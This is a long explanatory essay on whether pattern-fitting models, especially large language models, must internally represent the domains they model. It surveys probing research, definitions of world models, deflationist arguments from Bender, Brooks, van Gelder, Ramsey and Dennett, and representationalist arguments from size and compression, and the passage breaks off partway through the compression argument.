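# Whether a Pattern-Fitting Model Must Represent the Domain It Models

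## Fitting a pattern and representing a subject

A pattern-fitting model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a person or computer sets so that the function's outputs match example data. A straight line fitted to a scatter of measurements is one such model. Another is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which has billions of parameters and is fitted to text. Data is usually about something other than itself, and that subject is the model's domain. Astronomers' tables are about planets, records of games are about a board and its pieces, and most writing is about people and places.

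Such models can predict data very well. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a model that does so must also represent its domain, meaning that it has internal states that stand for planets, pieces or places and guide its behaviour because they stand for those things. Representationalists hold that fitting a rich domain well enough requires such states, or at least produces them in practice. Deflationists hold that the success can be explained without them, or with representations only in a thin sense. The answer matters outside philosophy because a model that is accurate only close to its example data may fail badly when used in new conditions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn 2026) makes this point and adds that the two camps have largely talked past each other because they lack shared concepts.

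### A falling stone

If air resistance is negligible, a stone dropped from rest falls 4.9 metres in one second, 19.6 metres in two and 44.1 metres in three. How far does it fall in four? *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (Wolfram, 2023) explains what a model is with a similar example, cannon balls dropped from the floors of the Tower of Pisa, and the options for finding the answer are the same here.

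One option is a table of the measurements. It reproduces all three without error and has no entry for four seconds.

A straight line has two parameters, a slope and a starting value. The usual way to choose them is least squares, which means picking the line with the smallest sum of squared gaps between it and the measurements. For the stone this line is d = 19.6t − 16.3, where d is the distance fallen and t the time. It misses the measurements by 1.6, 3.3 and 1.6 metres and gives about 62.1 metres for four seconds. It also puts the stone 16.3 metres above the hand at release.

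A quadratic, d = a + bt + ct², has three parameters, and the best fit, with a = 0, b = 0 and c = 4.9, matches all three measurements exactly. The exact match is weak evidence for the curve, because some quadratic passes through any three measurements taken at different times. The distance after four seconds is a better test. The curve predicts 78.4 metres, which is how far the stone falls.

The coefficient 4.9 is half the acceleration due to gravity near the Earth's surface, which is 9.8 metres per second per second. So a procedure that only made gaps small has produced a physical constant. The formula therefore seems to represent gravity, though it may not.

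Galileo had the same pattern but no theory of gravity to explain it. In the part of *Two New Sciences* that Fowler reprints in *Galileo on Uniform and Uniformly Accelerated Motion*, Galileo reports that the distances a body falls in successive equal times are in the ratio of the odd numbers, starting from 1. The stone falls 4.9, 14.7 and 24.5 metres in its first three seconds, a ratio of 1 to 3 to 5. The next odd number, 7, gives 34.3 metres for the fourth second and a total of 78.4. Yet one of Galileo's speakers sets aside the question of what causes the acceleration and dismisses the explanations of the time as fantasies not worth the trouble.

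A modern physicist reads more in the formula because they already know the physics behind it. *Exploring complex pattern formation with convolutional neural networks* (2021) works through a free-fall fit in which the equation contains the term ½gt² from the start, so the fit only supplies a value for g, the acceleration of gravity. Fits to real measurements are harder to interpret. *Discovery of Physics from Data* (2019) fits models to the recorded falls of several kinds of ball, and drag makes the data look as if each ball had its own slightly different gravity constant. A coefficient from such a fit combines the effects of gravity and air, and separating them requires knowledge of both.

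### Representing for whom?

Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, distinguishes being a representation for someone from being a representation in itself. He borrows the example of a rock hanging from a tree in the gardens of an Australian club, beside a sign explaining that a wet rock means rain and a swinging rock means wind. The rock carries information about the weather, as any rock outdoors does, but it represents the weather only for people who use it that way.

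The formula d = 4.9t² on a sheet of paper is in the same position as the rock. It does nothing until somebody uses it to calculate a distance from a time, and if it represents gravity, it does so for the modeller. The remark that a fitted line is just a line is persuasive largely because of cases like this.

A thermostat is a less clear case, because its metal strip bends with the temperature and switches the heating whether or not anyone is watching. Müller thinks the strip still does not represent temperature for the thermostat, since its job of measuring temperature comes from the people who put it there for their own purposes. Other philosophers hold that some functions are natural facts that need no interpreter, so a state in a frog's brain can represent a fly because it has the biological function of helping the frog catch flies. Müller leaves open whether anything has a function in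 that sense.

A neural network is more like the thermostat than the sheet of paper, because its internal numbers are inputs to further computation. It is unclear whether this makes the network itself a user of those numbers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that models are tools for a user, and that scientists still poorly understand what acts as the user inside a brain or a machine.

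### Inside a language model

A neural network is a large function built from many small ones, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training. Wolfram says the ChatGPT of early 2023 had 175 billion of them. The numbers that the neurons produce for a particular input are called activations, and they change with every input.

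Training a network works on the same principle as fitting the line. A formula called the loss measures how far the outputs are from the examples, and a computer adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce it. For the stone, the loss was the sum of squared gaps, which was about 16 for the line and 0 for the quadratic. Engineers then try the network on test data, which are examples not used in training, to see whether it generalises or has only memorised the training examples.

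A language model's basic task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given some text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is high when it gave the actual next token a low probability. The loss compares the network's outputs only with text, so if training leads to states that represent cities or chess positions, it does so indirectly.

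A table of which words follow which is not enough to predict text, because most long passages have never occurred before. Wolfram counts about 40,000 common English words, which allow some 60 trillion sequences of three, while a crawl of the web might hold a few hundred billion words in total. The network has to compute an answer for passages that are new, and the dispute is about how it does this.

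Researchers use probes to find out what the activations contain. They run many inputs through the network, record the activations, and train a second, very simple model, the probe, to predict some quantity from them, such as the latitude of a city mentioned in the text or whether a square on a game board is occupied. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the activations. If it also succeeds on inputs that the researchers held back, the activations contain the quantity in an easily readable form. But the researcher is the one reading it, so the problem of the hanging rock applies here too.

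### Four claims in one word

"The network represents its domain" can mean at least four things, each more ambitious than the one before.

In the most modest sense, an internal state represents a domain if it carries information about it, so that knowing the state helps to predict something in the domain. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes this precise using a standard measure, mutual information, I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). H(X) is the average surprise in learning the value of X, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. If fire breaks out on half of all days, and smoke appears on exactly those days, knowing whether there is smoke removes all the surprise about fire.

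It is easy for one thing to carry information about another in this sense. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability*, a review of how several fields talk about representation, that on this standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and causes represent their effects as much as effects represent their causes. Even the badly fitting line for the stone meets this standard, although its forecasts are poor. With measurements at one, two and three seconds, its slope is always twice the acceleration of gravity, on the Moon as on Earth, so anyone who knows the slope can work out gravity exactly.

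A stronger claim is that a model has structural correspondence with its domain, meaning that relations among its internal states mirror relations among things in the domain. On a good street map, places that are close together in the city are close together on the paper. A map has this property whether or not anyone consults it, so correspondence alone doesn't establish how the map is used. Yetman gives the example of using a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk. The map still corresponds to the city, but the correspondence plays no part in absorbing the milk.

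A further claim is that the system uses the state. Baker and colleagues stress that information can be relevant to a system's goals and easy to decode, yet have no effect on what the system does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing, which a probe can detect even though no later step uses it. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), counts this as a general problem for probing. Researchers address it with an intervention, in which they change the activations and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the supposed content.

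The most ambitious claim is that the state is about the domain, which implies that it can be wrong about the domain. Baker and colleagues describe someone wearing prism glasses who reaches for an object on the wrong side. The person's visual system carries as much information about the object's position as before, so a theory that deals only in information cannot account for the error. The state must also represent one thing in particular, not whatever accompanies it. In a language model's data, facts about Paris occur together with habits of writing about Paris. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that the states of a model trained only to predict text represent co-occurrence statistics, which describe which words tend to appear near each other. This view is compatible with the states carrying information about cities and with the network using those states. Different theories of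 what determines a state's content lead to different conclusions about what these states represent.

The order is by ambition and is not a strict logical hierarchy. As Baker and colleagues recount, biologists established that certain states in a frog's brain drive its strikes at prey, but what exactly those states represent is still debated. Also, not everyone reserves the word "representation" for the top of the scale. Yetman counts a state as a representation if it carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information and so behaves robustly with regard to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. The feature may be a property of the text or of the world, and Yetman takes no position on which it is in language models.

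### What counts as a world model

Much of the recent dispute uses the term "world model". At minimum, this means an internal representation of a domain's states. Stricter definitions also include how those states change. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) describes a system that has a world model by design. One network learns to model an agent's environment, and a second, small network learns to act using that model.

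Whether a language model is a world model can depend on the definition alone. *From Tokens to States* (2026) counts every language model that writes token by token as a special case of a world model, in which the text so far is the state of the world and each added token changes that state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a world model to be able to model data from all perceptual modalities, which rules out any text-only system regardless of how it works internally. Someone who uses the first definition will disagree with someone who uses the second about a text-only model, and no experiment on the model could settle the disagreement.

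A subtler mismatch can arise when writers use "world model" for different levels of a scale that Mitchell takes from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. A lookup table holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. Predicting their positions takes something like an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets. A simulator that includes gravitational forces can also show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Someone who finds a map in a network therefore does not contradict someone who denies that it contains a simulator.

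In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose criteria for a world model because they had watched heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. Their setting has a world, data from observing it, and a network that turns the data into activations and the activations into an output. Under their criteria, the activations contain a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can compute a simplified description of the world from them. In symbols, φ(w) = g(f(α(w))), where φ(w) is the description of the world w, α(w) is the data, f is the part of the network that produces the activations, and g is the simple function. The description φ must also be simple, or at least understandable to a person.

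Their standard example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to track whether the reviewer was pleased. Here the world includes the reviewers and their feelings, the simplified description is the reviewer's sentiment, and the probe reads a single number.

Since trivial cases would satisfy this definition, Li and colleagues add two conditions. A world model is learned only if no equally simple function could compute the same description from the input, and emergent only if no such function could compute it from the output. The falling stone shows why both conditions are needed. Suppose a network is given the distances a stone has fallen after one, two and three seconds on various planets, and must predict the distance after four. A probe finds the strength of gravity in the network's activations,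 but this meets neither condition. The acceleration of gravity is a linear function of the input, because it equals the third distance, minus twice the second, plus the first. On Earth, for example, 44.1 − 39.2 + 4.9 = 9.8. It is also a linear function of the output, because the fourth distance is always eight times the acceleration.

A world model is causal if it helps determine the network's output. Radford and colleagues tested this by fixing their neuron's value, and the network went on to write negative reviews when the value was zero and positive reviews when it was one. A world model may also be local, applying only to some kinds of input, and Li and colleagues suspect this is the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system. The criteria do not require a world model to work out the consequences of actions, so a map is enough. They cover information, correspondence and, through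 the causal condition, use, but they do not settle aboutness, because the researcher chooses both the description of the world and the function that links it to the network.

### Must and does

The claim that a successful model must represent its domain covers every possible model, so a single counterexample refutes it. Li and colleagues offer the counterexample of a program that could predict the next board position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. They think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Anyone who defends the claim therefore needs to add conditions, for example that the model has too little memory for a table or that it must handle situations outside its examples. One can then try to prove that representation follows from such conditions.

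Whether a particular network represents its domain is a question of fact about that network. The tic-tac-toe program has no bearing on it, because the fact that a table could do the job is no evidence that the network uses one. Likewise, researchers may find a causal world model in one network while another, equally accurate network has none. Freeborn describes two common reactions to AI systems that excel at one task and fail badly at the next. One is to ask how they could succeed without genuine understanding, and the other is to ask how they could fail if they had any. Both reactions involve inferring what is inside a system from what it gets right or wrong, and that inference needs either a proof or a look at the activations.

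## The deflationary position

Deflationists have different reasons for refusing to infer representation from accuracy. Some argue that a language model receives only the form of text and so cannot learn what the text is about. Others point to machines that behave successfully without any inner model. Still others think the word "representation" helps observers describe a system, but doubt that it names anything further inside the system. A person can hold any of these views without the other two.

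### An octopus on the telegraph line

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument about form in their 2020 paper on natural language understanding, *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and talk through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is superb at statistics and in time can predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

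The octopus handles small talk well because it has heard plenty of it. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends B the instructions. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it satisfies A with general praise of the kind B used to send. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks for help. The octopus can't connect the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks, so it can't give useful advice, and A would notice the deception if A lived long enough.

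The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning links the form of an utterance, which is the sounds or marks themselves, to something outside language. Bender and Koller treat it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what the speaker intends to communicate by it. To understand e is to work out i.
2. A language model trains on form alone. It gets many examples of e and none of i.
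3. No number of examples of e is enough to work out i.
4. Therefore a model cannot learn meaning from form alone.

The octopus example is meant to make premise 3 plausible. Bender and Koller add a second example, a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but never shown what any program does when it runs. They think it would be unfair to ask this model to execute a program, and unfair for the same reason to ask a language model to understand English. They allow that richer data could help, such as captioned photographs or code with tests that specify the correct results, because such data contains more than form.

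Critics reply that people write text in response to the world, so the world affects which forms occur. Suppose the islanders' messages mention that it takes three hours to walk from the spring to the beach, four from the beach to the cliff, and five from the spring to the cliff. If the octopus guesses that these numbers are distances on flat ground, only one shape fits, a triangle with a right angle at the beach. It can then predict that a camp halfway between the spring and the cliff is two and a half hours from the beach, though nobody has ever sent that number. It still cannot tell which way is north, whether its map is a mirror image or what a beach looks like, so form constrains meaning here without fixing it completely. Real text also carries this kind of information. Even a fixed list of numbers for each word, computed from which words occur near it, contains some geography.

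Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied premise 3 mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Their learner can ask whether two expressions have the same value, the kind of information a test in a computer program gives. If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can build internal stand-ins that match exactly when the values match. If values can change with context, as they do for variables in a program, the task can be uncomputable, meaning no procedure succeeds in every case. Many English words, such as "here" and "she", also change reference with context. So premise 3 is false for some languages if the learner has helpful data, and true for some others if the learner has to be perfect. Neither result covers a learner that only needs to be right most of the time.

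Premise 1 also limits the argument because, on Bender and Koller's definition, understanding requires working out what a speaker intends. The octopus may fail at that and still have an accurate map of the island. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that text alone does not teach a model to understand speakers. It leaves open whether the model represents the speakers' world.

### Stochastic parrots

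*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave this view its slogan, "stochastic parrots". It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. Most of the paper is about the risks of ever larger language models, including biased training data too large to document. It became famous partly because Gebru, who co-led a team on AI ethics at Google, left the company in a dispute over it.

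The empirical support came from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It scored well on tests of language understanding, but researchers had found that some of those scores depended on accidental clues. In a test by Niven and Kao (2019), BERT had to pick the assumption that made an argument work, and it reached 77 per cent. Words such as "not" happened to be more common in the correct answers. When Niven and Kao added a mirrored version of each question, so that these words no longer favoured either answer, BERT fell to 53 per cent, where guessing gives 50. This is strong evidence about BERT on that task but weak evidence about all language models, because a different network, or the same one with better training, may not need the clues.

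The paper also denied that a language model's text is grounded in "any model of the world". The reason it gave is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This is a reason to doubt that the model has communicative intentions or a model of its reader, but it has no obvious bearing on whether the model tracks the positions on a chessboard. The denial of a world model therefore depends on the earlier argument about form.

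Underwood (2021), in *Mapping Latent Spaces*, objected to the emphasis on intention because historians regularly find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and ruins that never had a single author with a clear purpose. This shows that text can be meaningful to readers without an intention behind it, but the meaning of a model's output would still be supplied by people other than the model.

Bender has not withdrawn the view. Bender's *Media* page lists a March 2026 Italian article, written with Alex Hanna, whose title calls ChatGPT a statistical imitation that seems intelligent but is not.

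### Robots that use the world as a model

Deflationists who start from behaviour dispute a different assumption, that a system must have a model of its surroundings to deal with them. Most designers of mobile robots in the 1980s made that assumption. Their robots sensed the room, built an internal description of it, used the description to plan a route and only then moved.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that for simple kinds of intelligence, explicit representations of the world get in the way, and that a robot does better to use the world as its own model. His robot Allen had layers of control that ran at the same time. The lowest kept it away from obstacles by treating each sonar echo as a push in the opposite direction. A second layer made it wander by choosing a new heading every so often, and a third sent it towards distant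 places. No layer contained a map of the room. Brooks's laboratory also built Herbert, which collected empty drink cans from desks. Herbert's hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand it a can although nobody had programmed it to accept one.

Brooks considered the reply that such robots have implicit representations. He answered that numbers pass from one part of the robot to another, but that nothing in it works like a symbol for an object that a reasoning process looks up. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later remark that people often criticise his paper for advocating "absolutely no representation". Brooks rejected that reading and said he was targeting the representation schemes of traditional AI.

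The robots show that a system can do a surprising amount without a map, but they show less about tasks that involve things the system cannot currently sense. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called such tasks "representation-hungry", and long-range planning is a standard example. In Brooks's own laboratory, Maja Matarić built a robot, Toto, that followed walls, recorded the landmarks it passed and used the record to find its way back to them. A language model that reads a list of chess moves is more like Toto than Herbert. It is given the moves but not the board, so it has to work out the position from the moves somehow, whether or not it stores a board in the process.

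### The steam-engine governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder extended this line of thought in "What might cognition be, if not computation?" (1995), using an example that doesn't involve a computer. A steam engine should run at a steady speed even when its load and steam pressure vary. James Watt solved this problem with a centrifugal governor, a device that had regulated millstones in windmills since the seventeenth century, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

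The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends hang from the spindle, and a linkage connects them to the steam valve. If the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the arms swing outwards and up. This partly closes the valve, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down. If the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop, the valve opens and the engine gets more steam.

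Van Gelder describes the arms with one equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, n is the gear ratio between engine and spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r measures friction. The three terms on the right correspond to the spin throwing the arms outwards, gravity pulling them down and friction damping their motion. When the engine runs steadily, the arms settle at a constant angle and the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 44 degrees when the spindle makes 50 turns a minute, and about 60 degrees when it makes 60.

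Van Gelder denies that the angle represents the speed, though he accepts that a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so lets a system behave appropriately towards it. Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, sets out van Gelder's four reasons and answers each.

Van Gelder first argues that the notion of representation has no explanatory use, because people usually explain the governor without mentioning representations. Bechtel replies that they use the notion without the word. The speed of a flywheel cannot open a valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to convert the speed into a form that the valve mechanism could use. Anyone explaining the governor to a puzzled listener would begin by pointing out that the arms register the speed.

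Van Gelder also argues that correlation alone between angle and speed would not make one represent the other. Bechtel agrees, and says that representation also requires a user. In the governor, the user is the valve, which opens and closes according to the angle.

Van Gelder adds that outside steady running, the angle of the arms does not even correlate simply with the speed, because the arms take time to move and the angle lags behind. Bechtel still counts the angle as a representation, but a slightly late or inaccurate one. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, in which an alarm for radiation leaks gives only false alarms because no leak ever occurs. The alarms still represent leaks because that is their function.

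The reason van Gelder considers deepest is that the arm's angle and the engine's speed continuously determine each other. He thinks this relationship is too subtle to describe as one thing standing in for another. Bechtel sees no conflict, since a state can stand in for something while helping to change it.

Bechtel's argument about information and use is the stronger one. If someone holds the arms at 60 degrees while the spindle makes only 50 turns a minute, the valve closes as far as it would at 60 turns, so the angle controls the valve and normally carries information about the speed. But van Gelder can accept all of this. Both philosophers describe the same mechanism and predict the same result, and they still disagree only about whether the word "represents" adds anything to the description. Bechtel calls the angle a very low-level representation and suggests that van Gelder may really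 be objecting to more sophisticated kinds.

### What a representation has to do

William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that anyone who calls a state a representation must explain what job it does as a representation, beyond being a link in a causal chain. His example of a mere link is a gun's firing pin. The pin's movement reliably follows the pull of the trigger and causes the shot, but saying that the pin represents the trigger finger doesn't help explain how the gun works.

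Ramsey thinks many supposed representations in the brain, including cells that respond to a particular stimulus and trigger a response, are like the pin. The philosopher Fred Dretske had argued that such a state becomes a representation when learning gives it its role because of what it indicates. Ramsey answers that a part chosen for being a reliable relay is still a relay. Ramsey concludes that most of the states cognitive scientists call representations do not qualify (Wu, 2026, *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*).

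Maps and models do qualify as representations. For example, two toy cars might drive along an S-shaped track with walls. One has rods at its sides that touch the walls and turn the wheels. The other has an S-shaped groove inside it, and as the car moves forward, a pin follows the groove and steers. The rods only relay contact with the walls to the wheels. The groove works because it has the same shape as the track, and it can be wrong, since it would steer the car into a wall on a track with a different shape. The structural correspondence between the groove and the track helps steer the car, even if no observer interprets the groove.

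This demand is hard for research on neural networks to meet, because evidence from probing and intervention, even taken together, is compatible with a state being a mere relay. A gun's firing pin only relays the trigger's movement, yet an observer can read the trigger's position off the pin, as a probe would, and pushing the pin fires the gun, as in a successful intervention. Wu sets an even stricter standard. The system must be able to use a state for what it is about, not merely for its place in a statistical pattern, and the state's errors must count as errors within the system's own organisation as well as for an outside observer.

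Alex Morgan objected in "Representations Gone Mental" (2014) that relays and maps are hard to tell apart. In the governor, for example, a higher speed goes with a larger arm angle, so the order of the angles mirrors the order of the speeds, and the valve uses this simple structural correspondence. One remaining difference is that the arms follow the speed only while the spindle is turning them, whereas the groove can guide the car through a bend that no sensor has reached. If this is the difference that matters, researchers can investigate Ramsey's demand by testing whether a network's internal states let it work out facts about the domain that are not given directly in its current input.

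### Describing a system from outside

Daniel Dennett thinks it is often a mistake to look for the one inner part that does the representing. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. The first is to trace the physics of its circuits, and the second is to study what its program is designed to do. The third, the intentional stance, is to treat the computer as a player that knows the position and wants to win, and to work out which move would be best. Dennett thinks that if this third way predicts the computer's moves reliably, the computer has beliefs and goals in the only sense there is.

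Dennett had earlier described a programmer who said that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was true and helped predict the program's play, but no single part of the program contained such an instruction. The tendency arose from many parts working together.

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every element. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off at each step depending on their eight neighbours. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. An observer who knows this can predict that after 400 steps the glider will be 100 cells further along, if nothing is in its way, without applying the rule to any cell. Gliders are not part of the rule. Dennett takes beliefs to be patterns of this kind, so he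 does not regard descriptions of them as fictions. He accepts that two observers may prefer different descriptions with different errors, and that there may be no further fact that determines who is right.

On this view, "the model represents Paris as being in France" is a summary of how the model answers questions. However, a description of behaviour alone can miss differences in how systems produce their answers. A tic-tac-toe program that uses a table can answer exactly like one that computes each position, but changing one table entry spoils one answer, while changing the other program's record of a single square can alter many answers consistently. Dennett can reply that there are also real patterns in activations, and that a researcher has found one if describing a network's activations as a board better predicts its behaviour. But then his view permits quite strong claims about world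 models.

Frances Egan's more recent account of mental content (2014) is similar to this view. As Wu presents it, theorists who attribute content to physical states are projecting an interpretation onto them. Wu replies that this leaves unexplained why some systems are eligible for such an interpretation and others are not. The same issue arises with some recent theorems about control, which prove only that an observer can interpret a successful regulator as having a model.

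### Failed predictions

Several deflationists also predicted what language models would never do, and some of these predictions have failed. In an appendix to their 2020 octopus paper, Bender and Koller had GPT-2 complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". It got the sum wrong, and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. That year OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which was also trained only on text, got all its two-digit additions right after seeing some examples. In early 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a far more powerful successor to GPT-3 would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

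Today's chatbots can also suggest what to do about a bear. This counts less against premise 3 than it may seem to, because the web contains far more about bears than two islanders' telegrams do, and many current models also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers. Success at predicting the output of programs does not settle the Java case either, because public code often comes with the tests and sample results that Bender and Koller excluded.

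Bender has continued to describe the models' successes as accidental, saying in a 2024 lecture that correct output is "just by chance" and comparing a language model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers (The Student Life, *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*). Taken literally, the claim is false, because a model's answers depend on the question, unlike the toy's, and random guesses would almost never give the right two-digit sum. It is more plausible as a claim about training, which rewards a model for likely text, making truth a by-product when likely text is also true. No test score can refute this version of the claim, but it also gives no reason to expect low scores.

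Other deflationary claims never included such forecasts. Van Gelder chose the governor as his example because it works well. Ramsey's demand applies to a relay no matter how well it performs, and Dennett's stance becomes more useful as a system's behaviour improves. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that a language model's outputs count as correct, justified or responsible only within human practices, in which people commit themselves to what they say and others can hold them to it. He is explicit that a model takes on no such commitments, however capable it is. He applies this even to experiments by Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, who inserted concepts into models' activations and found that the models could sometimes report them. In Fenoglio's view, such reports show a causal link between internal states and words but do not make the model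 answerable for what it reports.

Fenoglio acknowledges that no behavioural evidence could satisfy his criterion, which concerns a system's position in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, not its abilities. Better models therefore would not refute his argument, but we also learn little from it about their internal workings. A network could contain an accurate, working model of a chessboard and still fail to meet the criterion.

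## The representationalist position

Representationalists argue that predicting text well is too hard for a system with no internal states that stand for what the text is about. Some make the strong claim that such states are necessary for good prediction. Others make the moderate claim that training tends to produce them. Defenders of the strong claim have to exclude cases like the tic-tac-toe table, for example by limiting memory, and some try to prove theorems on that basis. The moderate claim allows exceptions, but it depends on evidence from actual networks, such as the rough maps researchers have decoded from language models.

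Three general arguments bear on these claims. They concern the size of the task, the link between prediction and compression, and the problems AI systems can now solve.

### The argument from size

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the number GPT-3 had, there are 50,000²⁰ or roughly 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens. The argument starts from this number:

1. A language model makes sensible predictions after sequences that nobody has written before.
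2. No network could store a separate answer for every sequence it might receive.
3. The network therefore computes its answers from something far more compact than a list.
4. This compact thing is a model of the domain.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a network can store by training language models on random strings. These strings contain no patterns, so a model can only predict them by memorising them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits, based on this and earlier work. By that estimate, a network with a trillion parameters holds at most 4 × 10¹² bits.

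Most of the 10⁹⁴ sequences are gibberish that nobody will ever type, but leaving them out doesn't solve the list's problem. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines that a large team writes down every conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. A machine stores them all. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After each new sentence, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. The machine could pass an hour-long conversation test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.

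Block quotes the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If only 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, the machine needs 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour.

Physical limits would restrict a memorizing machine to very short conversations. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber 2014) assumes that speech carries about 17 bits of information a second, so every extra 0.06 seconds of conversation doubles the size of the table. It allows the machine one bit of storage in every cube 10⁻³⁵ metres across, and requires only that answers travel from the storage to the speaker no faster than light. Even this machine would run out of storage after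 about 27 seconds of conversation. A machine a mile in radius that stores a terabit in each cubic centimetre would run out in less than six seconds.

Block's argument is about intelligence, but his machine is also a conversational version of the tic-tac-toe table. Its entries record what to say next, and nothing in it keeps track of what is being discussed. But systems of feasible size cannot work by complete lookup, so steps 1 to 3 are sound.

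Step 4 does not follow from them. A table of how often each token follows each other token has 2.5 billion entries, which fit on a laptop. A program can multiply entries together to give a probability to any of the 10⁹⁴ sequences. The table is compact and is not a list of answers, but it only records which token comes after which. It also predicts text badly, so the argument needs a premise about accuracy, which cannot be derived from counting sequences.

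In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque tried to close the gap with a simpler task. He imagined a person who cannot add, in a room with a book of instructions. The person receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return each total. A book that listed every answer would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, but a pamphlet is enough if it contains the sums of single digits and rules for working through the columns and carrying.

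Levesque admits that ruling out the giant book does not rule out other tricks. But he thinks there are none for addition, because any procedure that takes the numbers apart, works on the pieces and gets every total right is a way of adding, however odd it looks. He argues that unrestricted conversation is far more complex than addition, so it must be even harder to fake.

This last step is weaker, because another of Block's imaginary machines can converse without an ever-growing table. It simulates a particular person by calculating the path of every particle in their body, and it solves the same equations however long the conversation lasts. It would discuss bears as well as the person does, but its equations describe the person. If the person's brain represents bears, the simulation reproduces that representation only indirectly. Similarly, a language model might succeed because it models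 how people write, even if it has a poor model of what they write about.

### The argument from compression

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that a network trained to predict text learns a compressed representation of the world. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes him calling text "a projection of the world".

The argument relies on a mathematical link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next token probability p, a program that uses the model can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with probability one half takes 1 bit, and one with probability one in a thousand takes about 10. Training a language model reduces the average of this quantity, so better prediction means shorter files. A complete description of the text must also include the model, so its total length is L(M) + L(D|M), the length of the model plus the length of the data given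 the model.

The argument can then be put as follows:

1. Facts about the world shape text, and one fact often shapes many passages.
2. The shortest description of the text states such a fact once and does not list all its effects.
3. Training moves a network towards a short description.
4. A well-trained network therefore contains facts about the world.

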